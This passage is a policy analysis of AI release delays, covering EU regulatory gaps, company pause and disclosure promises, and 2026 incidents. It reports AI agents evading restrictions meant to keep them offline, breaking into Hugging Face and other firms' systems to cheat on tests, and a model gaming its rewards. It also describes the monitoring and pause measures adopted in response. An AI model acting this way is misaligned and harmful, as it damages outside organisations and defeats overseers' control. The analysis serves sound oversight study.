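| Fable 5, 2026 | All users | 19 days | US export controls | Commerce, by order; Anthropic extended the block to Americans |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Everyone outside the preview | 13 days | None | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Google Bard, 2023 | Users in the EU | 64 days | GDPR | Google, after questions from Ireland's regulator |
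| Meta AI, 2024–25 | Users in the EU | 336 days | GDPR | Meta, after a dispute over training data |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024–25 | Users in the EU | 154 days | Digital Markets Act | Apple |

The gap for Bard, Google's chatbot, starts on 10 May 2023, when Google opened it to 180 countries. The gap would be 114 days if counted from Bard's first release in the United States and Britain that March. The gap for Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook and WhatsApp, starts in April 2024, when Meta first expanded it beyond the United States.

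Italy's delay was the only one ordered by a European regulator. At the end of March 2023, the data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training and because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April with a clearer privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. These changes were improvements, but they did not stop ChatGPT from inventing false statements about people, which the regulator had also complained about.

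The suspension was also easy to get around. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools that bypass such blocks rose.

Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU in June 2023, but Ireland's regulator said the company had not given it enough information about privacy. Google added privacy controls and explanations, and launched in July. Bard had been available since March in Britain, which has nearly the same data protection law, so the law alone cannot explain the gap, and the Irish regulator's questions probably mattered. Europeans could use ChatGPT throughout, so the delay did little to protect them from risks specific to chatbots.

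Meta's delay was longer and its benefits are harder to find. In June 2024 Ireland's regulator asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta agreed, and itself chose to hold back its assistant in Europe, saying that without such data it could offer only a second-rate one. In March 2025 it launched a more limited version anyway, with a model it had not trained on EU users' data.

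Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. The European Commission had not ordered Apple to wait. The act's requirements covered iPhones and iPads but not Macs. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, worked on Macs in the EU from October 2024 for people who set their language to American English. This difference between devices makes Apple's legal explanation plausible and suggests that safety was not the reason. But the March 2025 update also added French, German and other languages, so translation may account for part of the wait for many users.

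None of these gaps came from the EU's AI Act, whose high-risk duties the Omnibus has since postponed. The companies' own decisions produced longer delays than the orders did, though with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. One possible reason is that a company under an order knows what it must fix, while a company unsure what a law requires may wait until that is clear. Companies can also use a delay to pressure regulators, since disappointed customers may blame the law.

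### Whom a delay holds back

A delay helps defenders only if they can do something during it that attackers cannot. *The Oracle's Gambit* explains this as a race over each software flaw. An attacker has to find the flaw, write an exploit and use it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write and test a patch, ship it and wait for users to install it. Shipping the patch can help the attacker, who may compare the old and new versions of the program to locate the flaw.

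Because the defender's route is longer, giving both sides a better model at once leaves the attacker ahead. Withholding it from both does not help either, since they continue the same race with older tools. The defender gains only by getting the better model first. The paper sets each side's abilities by polling a panel of language models, so its ranking of these policies is more useful than any exact timetable.

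By this reasoning, the order of 12 June was poorly designed. It took Mythos 5 from selected defenders and Fable 5 from everyone else, which removed the defenders' advantage. The partial reopening of 26 June restored some of that advantage. The GPT-5.6 preview was better designed but did not last long.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* makes it possible to estimate how short. In its model, a head start works if a selected defender deploys protection before attackers get an equivalent model and before public release. If defenders finish deployment at an average rate μ, attackers find a substitute at an average rate λ, and the head start lasts for a time τ, the probability of success is

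μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In this example, defenders need 30 days on average, an invented figure. The first row below is based on the paper's baseline assumption about attackers, and the second is based on the assumption that attackers soon gain access to a rival's similar model.

| Average time until attackers find a substitute | Success with a 13-day head start | Success with a 90-day head start |
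|---|---|---|
| About a year | 35% | 89% |
| 30 days | 29% | 50% |

A 13-day preview would usually end too soon. A longer preview helps a great deal when no substitute exists, but much less when competitors are close behind. The calculation also covers only defenders on the list. Everyone else must wait for the public release, as attackers do.

If nobody gets early access, a restriction gives an advantage, while it lasts, to whoever can find a substitute fastest. The paper distinguishes sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, from scattered defenders with few resources. Sophisticated attackers can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or switch to a foreign model. At the paper's assumed baseline rates, about 61% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after a year. After 18 days, only about 5% and 3% would, so a restriction as short as the one on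 Fable 5 would hold back nearly everyone in both groups.

The actual case was less favourable to the government, at least for the ability that prompted the order. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers already had substitutes for it, including Kimi K2.7, which an American licence rule could not withdraw. The suspension would have delayed attackers very little, while legitimate users lost everything else Fable 5 could do.

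The argument for restriction is stronger for opportunistic attackers, people with little skill or money who would use a dangerous model if it were easy to get. They have few substitutes, so almost all of the capability they gain from a public release is new to them. A suspension stops them only while it lasts. Safeguards that remain after release can keep deterring them if bypassing those safeguards takes more skill than they have.

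## Company promises to pause and promises to publish

Some AI developers have voluntarily promised to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready, and most large developers have promised to publish what they know about their models' risks. Companies can make these promises without waiting for a legislature, but they can drop them just as quickly.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI set an early precedent with GPT-2, a language model it announced on 14 February 2019. The company feared people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or automate spam, so it published only a small version at first and released larger ones in May and August. It released the full model on 5 November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

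OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model by almost nine months, but it is unclear whether the delay protected anyone. Two computer science graduates published their own replica of the full model in August, more than two months before OpenAI's release, and the lack of misuse may mean that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. Waiting cost OpenAI little because it was not yet selling access to its models, whereas companies that made later promises faced much stronger commercial pressure.

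### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

The policy used a scale of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. The pause was supposed to work in four steps.

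1. Anthropic would test for the next level's dangers every three months, and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in methods.
2. The tests would give a warning early, while the model was still about a factor of six below the danger point. Six is more than four, so training should not pass the danger point between two tests.
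3. If a test gave a warning before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were, unless closer study revealed a false alarm.
4. Before Anthropic deployed a level 3 model, experts would have to try to get catastrophic help from it and fail.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's reckless AI development threatened imminent global catastrophe. The policy expressly ruled out using competitors' dangerous models as an excuse for building one.

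The same document promised to publish test results where possible, but only after deployment. As written, then, the promise to publish could not delay a release, unlike the promise to pause.

### Rules that changed before they applied

Anthropic is not known to have paused training or postponed a release between 2023 and 2025 because its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. It did revise several rules that might have required such a pause or delay. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a reason for each change.

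| Date | Earlier rule | New rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test at least every three months | Test after six months of accumulated improvements | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
| March 2025 | Define the level 4 tests before training a level 3 model | Reconsider every danger threshold when upgrading safeguards | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
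| May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider | The dangers at this level do not depend much on such insiders |

In October 2024 the company also admitted to some lapses, which are still listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal, but without that buffer the second step does not ensure that a warning will come in time.

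Anthropic first used the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. It had dropped one related duty that March, and it narrowed another in May. The reasons it gave are plausible, and it had written in its 2023 policy that the rules would change with experience. But if a company can rewrite a rule just before it takes effect, the rule will rarely force it to delay a release.

Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop classifiers that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. But it also says that it met the level 3 standard at a reasonable cost, and it does not say that it delayed any launch.

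### How version 3.0 changed the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this language. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its level 3 safeguards whatever its competitors do. More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop state hackers from stealing a model, are now mostly recommendations for the industry.

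Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Version 3.0 defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
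- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation is likely to arise often. Amodei estimates that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead is unusual. The second requires detailed knowledge of every competitor's safeguards, and competitors publish little about them. Much of what remains of Anthropic's promise to pause therefore depends on how well other companies keep their promises to publish.

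Anthropic's main reason for the change is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reports. Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen when it rewrote the policy.

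Anthropic gives three further reasons. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve, since RAND, a research organisation, had judged its own highest standard of model security "currently not possible". The tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Biology shows why the tests were a problem. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick knowledge tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Risk is hard to measure quickly enough, which is a good objection to any company rule or law that requires a pause at a fixed level of danger.

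The old policy may also have made Anthropic reluctant to admit that it had reached a threshold, since an admission would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports this as one of the company's arguments for the rewrite. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to develop a case identifying the main risks of a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Two weeks after the announcement, version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only the more demanding one. Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage anyway.

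### What critics said about dropping the promise

Williams and Freund, who work at the policy institute GovAI, initially disliked the new version. They thought the promise to pause had made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to release a model without adequate safeguards. An actual pause would also have been a credible sign of danger, because it would have cost the company money. They doubt that a report could have the same effect if it called the risk unacceptable and then defended the release.

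They also warn that competitors that copied Anthropic's policy may now weaken their own promises without adding any transparency, and that people who took the old promise as binding may not believe the new ones. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's later call for a legal waiting period partly answers this last criticism.

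Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive about the change, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. Since October 2024, an exception to the promise had also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. They conclude that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it would not keep.

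That seems right about honesty, but the change still removed a possible cause of delay. Outsiders could have cited the old wording against Anthropic if it had released a model too early. In the July 2026 version, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which gives critics much less to hold it to. Even without the promise, Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview to a small group of partners.

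### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Version 3.0 added two kinds of publication. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists Anthropic's nonbinding goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. On 2 April, less than six weeks after the policy took effect, Anthropic announced that it had met two of these goals by launching some ambitious security research and completing an internal report on data retention. Neither goal sets a condition for releasing a model.

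Risk Reports are more relevant to release decisions than system cards, because they must estimate the overall risk, explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it, and cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the public ones. If Anthropic considers a model dangerous, it must say so even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier company that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

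But Anthropic does not have to delay a release until a Risk Report is ready. It publishes the reports every three to six months, and under its policy they do not accompany each new model. When the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it only has to discuss how the model changes the earlier analysis, in a system card or elsewhere.

Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that the public version is hard to judge. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. Its leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that chooses some of the directors) decide whether the omissions are significant. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, but the policy does not require Anthropic to delay a model's release until they finish.

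Later versions changed who can see and check the reports. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version. This is reasonable given the company's growth and the sensitivity of some details. But employees are among the few people who could object before a release, and fewer of them will now have the full information.

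### Exceptions for risky rivals

OpenAI had already made its safeguards partly dependent on competitors. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

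This exception is narrower than the one Anthropic adopted in October 2024. OpenAI's applies only after a rival has released something, while Anthropic could have acted on a forecast that a rival was about to cross a threshold. Both policies started with strict requirements that the company could relax because of a competitor. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy went further by starting with weaker requirements, which Anthropic strengthens if it has a clear lead or its competitors are equally careful.

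Such exceptions are sensible in that holding back a second dangerous model does little to protect people who already face an equivalent one. But they also allow the least careful developer to loosen everyone else's rules. Suppose one company releases a model with no protection against a certain misuse. A second company could then weaken its own protection and still be safer than the first, and a third could cite both. OpenAI's requirement to acknowledge the change would at least make this visible. But OpenAI judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and the model may be ready to launch by the time it announces an adjustment.

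### Whether reports arrived with their models

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would publish a report on every significant new public release, but they set no deadline for the reports. Three launches in 2025 showed how much leeway this and similar promises gave companies.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March 2025. It called this first version experimental and planned to publish the model card, another name for a system card, once the model became generally available. It published the card before then, about three weeks after the public started using the model.

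OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It said it would not publish a separate one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, also without a card, although it presented the model as one of the most capable in the world. Safety researchers at competing companies publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after launch.

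The companies did not delay any of these releases to publish a report first. Google and OpenAI could say they had kept their word because they decided which releases their promises covered. Criticism of xAI may have hastened its report, but customers could use the model the whole time.

Many other models have come out on the same day as their system cards, perhaps because the company held the launch until the card was ready, or only because its staff finished in time. There is no well-documented case of a developer postponing a launch because the card was late. Writing up tests that a company has already run presumably takes days or weeks, so even a strict rule would cause only a short delay. Under SB 53's reporting duty, a launch like Grok 4's could now bring a fine.

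Companies' wider record on openness has also worsened. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their data, computing power, models and users. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. The fall is partly because the researchers changed the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

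The index is also only a rough guide to whether disclosure could delay a release. A company can earn points for describing where its training data came from, but customers learn little from that about whether the model is dangerous.

### What a system card leaves out

A system card describes a model at one moment, but developers keep changing their models after launch. They may retrain a model, alter the instructions it receives before each conversation, or replace the classifier that blocks dangerous requests. *Silent Updates* calls a change silent if it materially affects what users see and the company does not disclose it.

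The study scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions on matters such as version names, records of changes and safety tests. The maximum score was 37 points, and the average was 16.4, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, and six compared the safety of different versions. But none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one described in the safety report.

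The study also covered seven companies that host other developers' models. Six met three of the study's four criteria. The main gaps concerned changes to the models, such as compressing them to make them cheaper to run.

One person did the scoring, using only public information, so small differences between companies' scores mean little. The lack of a link between models and reports is a more reliable finding. A co-author checked the evidence behind the scores, and the researchers searched for counterexamples wherever every company had scored zero.

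Such updates also make it harder to say when a release happens. DeepSeek has offered its customers a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, while the model behind that name has advanced through several versions. DeepSeek recorded an upgrade in its public changelog, but a developer could in principle deliver a more dangerous model the same way, without a new card or a launch for the public to object to.

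A system card may also reveal little about how the company has already used the model. In their paper on internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues propose facts that developers should disclose, including how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much computing power goes to internal models. They suggest reporting test scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The paper does not survey what companies publish now.

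A schedule like this would let outsiders learn of a danger before launch, while they could still press for a delay. But some of the same facts could lead competitors to speed up. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company may accelerate its own internal research if it sees a rival moving computing power into such work.

### Why selective disclosure weakens pressure to wait

Outsiders could in principle treat a missing test result as a bad sign, but only if they know that the developer ran the test. If every developer with good news publishes it, an unpublished result suggests bad news.

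Suppose that 15% of new models have a certain dangerous ability, that half of developers test for it, and that the tests are always right. Developers publish good results and leave out bad ones. When a system card does not mention the ability, the probability that the model has it is

0.15 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15) ≈ 26%.

Publishing a bad result would have raised that probability to 100%. When the developer leaves the result out, outsiders can't tell it apart from companies that never ran the test, so customers, staff and officials have much less reason to demand a delay. If nine in ten developers ran the test, silence would imply a probability of about 64%. If all of them did, silence would imply 100%. A rule requiring every developer to run the same tests would therefore make selective disclosure much less useful, even if some companies still left out their results.

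In practice, tests are not always right, which gives developers more leeway. Anthropic's lapses in 2024 show that a company can unintentionally miss some of a model's abilities, and a model's card may report a low score with little indication of how hard the testers tried to get a high one.

Developers can legitimately withhold some details, since a full account of a jailbreak could help attackers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how computer security experts deal with a similar problem. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and publish after a delay, which gives the maker time to fix it. Hiding the flaw permanently would not stop an attacker from finding it independently.

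Developers could do something similar by giving a regulator the full test results before launch and publishing the sensitive parts once the safeguards are fixed.

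## What developers did when risks became known in 2026

Supporters of disclosure expect developers to hold a model back once outsiders know it is dangerous. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had something alarming to disclose, mostly because their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Most of these cases have at least rough dates for when the developer learned of the danger, when the public learned of it, and when the developer held something back. The order of these dates helps distinguish between three explanations.

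- Publicity caused the restraint. If so, developers should act after the public finds out and do little about dangers that stay private.
- Private knowledge caused both the restraint and the disclosure. If so, developers should act soon after their own discovery, whether or not outsiders know.
- Fear of regulation caused both. If so, developers should act when officials seem likely to intervene, and make sure those officials hear about it.

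Most of the dates come from the developers. It can also be hard to tell when a company learned of a danger, since a research team may see a warning sign weeks before anyone with the power to stop the work does.

### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

Anthropic became concerned about Claude Mythos Preview while still training it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs of strong capabilities led the company to review the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. It had never held such a review before. Staff got an early version on 24 February. In testing, the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

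The public first heard of the model by accident, on 26 March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a data store that anyone could search. The draft included a plan to give the model first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their software before attackers had anything similar, so Anthropic had planned a cautious release before there was any publicity. The draft also described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, which gave Anthropic other reasons to wait.

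On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It restricted the model mainly because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The company had assessed the model under that policy, concentrating on weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and judged the catastrophic risks to be low.

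Anthropic, as quoted by Willison, made wider release of such models conditional on progress on safeguards that detect and block their most dangerous outputs. The company planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. On 9 June, 63 days after the April announcement, it released Fable 5, the first publicly available model in the same class as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had by then been using a model of this class for 15 weeks.

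Fear of regulation is a weak explanation for this restriction. Anthropic announced it two months before the Commerce Department used export controls against the company, and the system card doesn't mention any official request in explaining the decision.

Anthropic also took precautions that outsiders could not have demanded at the time. It disclosed several of them on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning because the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer.

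These steps fit the private-knowledge explanation, but not all are strong evidence of restraint. A model that games its rewards is also a worse product, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to retrain it. The April freeze applied to changes in the training tasks, not to training itself. Anthropic described these measures only after its models had broken into other organisations' systems, when it had a strong interest in showing it had been careful.

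### Missed warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the private-knowledge explanation, because some employees saw warning signs about seven weeks before the company stopped the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in training runs that May and June got around restrictions meant to keep them offline and separate from each other. An internal team noticed signs of both problems in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the leaders who handled it did not understand how significant those signs were. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests. On 11 July, agents in those tests began breaking into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find answers so they could cheat.

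Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI staff began shutting down the tests in response to an internal security alert. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI began to act two days before the public learned of its role. But Hugging Face was already investigating, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping it secret. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it fixed the flaws.

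OpenAI then paused some work for longer. It stopped using frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and resumed each kind of work once it was satisfied with the controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and held back its largest planned training run. It announced these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), apparently after the two-week pause had ended. The largest run restarted on 28 August. If the hold on that run began after OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, it lasted at most 39 days.

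Publicity may have contributed to these longer pauses, which OpenAI probably began after its role became public. But the company was also learning more about the breach, and by early August it had worrying results from Astra, its next model. OpenAI cites both as reasons for slowing down, and the dates can't show how much each one mattered.

The missed warnings suggest that a company's private knowledge of risks leads to restraint only if it reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. The monitoring uses about 20% as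 much computing power as the work it monitors, so it may slow research even when nothing goes wrong.

The breach had less effect on the models responsible for it than on those still in training. OpenAI deactivated the one mainly responsible, a research model it had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, also took part, but OpenAI said the incident had not affected the availability of its products. The company had some justification for leaving the model on sale, because the tests had run without many of the protections that customers' versions have. In later tests, which OpenAI ran itself, the normal ChatGPT setup cut a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems by more than a factor of 100.

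OpenAI eventually published a good deal about its mistakes. In its technical report, the company disclosed that it had missed several warning signs (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). But OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Their review therefore didn't cover the warnings in May, which mattered most for judging whether the company could have acted sooner.

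### How one disclosure exposed other breaches

OpenAI's announcement also prompted Anthropic to review its own past test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an unusually complete timeline. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, after seeing signs that Claude had reached the internet. By 24 July it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. It notified those organisations and Irregular, the security company involved in the tests, on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July.

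Publicity about OpenAI's breach indirectly led Anthropic to stop the evaluations. Anthropic found its own breaches, which went back three months, only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its test runs. Six of the 141,006 runs it searched had involved a breach. Anthropic stopped the evaluations a week before the public knew about these breaches, so publicity about them cannot have caused the halt. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

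Anthropic paused some testing and training. It resumed external cybersecurity evaluations after "several weeks", according to Reuters, and internal ones sooner. It also paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and part of that work remained on hold at the end of August. Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading AI companies to reveal a training pause. As with OpenAI, the public learned of the pause when most of it was over, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

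Anthropic doesn't mention a postponed release in its account. Stopping outside tests could delay a release, but only if the company refuses to launch without the results. If it launches anyway, it will know less about the model's dangers.

Disclosure duties would not have revealed this danger earlier, because Anthropic didn't know about it. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for this kind of behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that has no legitimate solution.

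Irregular had also tested models for Google and Meta. It told all the affected developers about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta disclosed its breach on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration that had let its Muse model reach the internet, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta said the model had not escaped a secure test environment or carried out a sophisticated attack. It also delayed a Muse launch, but it is unclear whether it decided this before or after the breach became public.

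In May, a Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a security test. Irregular alerted Google at the end of July, but Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. It confirmed the incident on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

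Google argued that it had no need to announce the breaches because they caused no harm and the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their software. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, replied that the larger problem was models going beyond their limits and carrying out real attacks. Google's case was milder than Anthropic's, because Opus 4.7 kept going even after identifying a system as a real company's. But Cable's objection seems stronger than Google's argument, because Gemini lacked the permission that companies give bug bounty researchers.

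Google also said that it had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, so some officials may have known while the public didn't. There were no reports that Google paused training, testing or a release over the breaches during those seven weeks. It may have done so quietly, as Anthropic did in the spring, but it would have had an obvious reason to mention a pause when defending its silence.

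Anthropic, Meta and Google all learned of their breaches in late July, and the same testing company was involved each time. Anthropic told the public in less than a week, Meta in about a week or slightly more, and Google only when a newspaper asked. The companies had similar knowledge but disclosed it very differently, so private knowledge alone doesn't explain why companies disclose. The severity of each case and the companies' attitudes to openness probably both mattered.

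### GPT-6 Astra's restricted release

OpenAI's Astra is the best example of a published safety framework affecting a release. The company's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, requires stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level of cyber risk. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and said it was pausing internal work on Astra wherever that work did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

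The announcement came only a day after the conclusion, so outside pressure over Astra could not have caused this restraint. The public already knew about the Hugging Face breach, which may have made OpenAI more cautious, although Astra played no part in the breach. Axios reported that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

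On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. In expert-led tests, the model had turned unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working attacks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month but kept its most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. It planned to extend them later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to people doing defensive work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, also attributed the restriction to concerns about hacking.

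OpenAI had not announced an earlier launch date, so the length of the delay can only be estimated from the 25 days between the first warning and the decision that Astra was safe to release. The restriction on Astra's strongest functions had no end date. Most customers could still use the model for everything else, though OpenAI warned that its safeguards might sometimes block legitimate work.

OpenAI reported better safeguards by the end of this period. In its tests of attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, inspired by the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its normal protections tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. These results are OpenAI's own and do not measure the effect of the delay. The company credits several long-running research projects for Astra's better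 behaviour, so much of the improvement may have come before August.

Fear of regulation could also have contributed to the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. OpenAI might have done this because it was worried about government intervention, especially after officials had restricted Anthropic's models in June and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, or simply because it wanted to cooperate. SB 53 gave OpenAI another reason to follow its framework. The fine for breaking it would be tiny for OpenAI, but a public accusation that it had broken its own rules to release its most dangerous model could have harmed it far more.

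### GPT-6.1 Astra is held back

OpenAI went further with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying on 28 September that it was delaying the release because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI needed to balance against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

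The problem was the model's behavior, whereas with the first Astra it had been the model's abilities. Developers usually delay a model with dangerous abilities by restricting those abilities or vetting its users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Those measures might not help if the model exceeds its instructions while doing ordinary work for an honest customer, so OpenAI had more reason to hold back the whole release.

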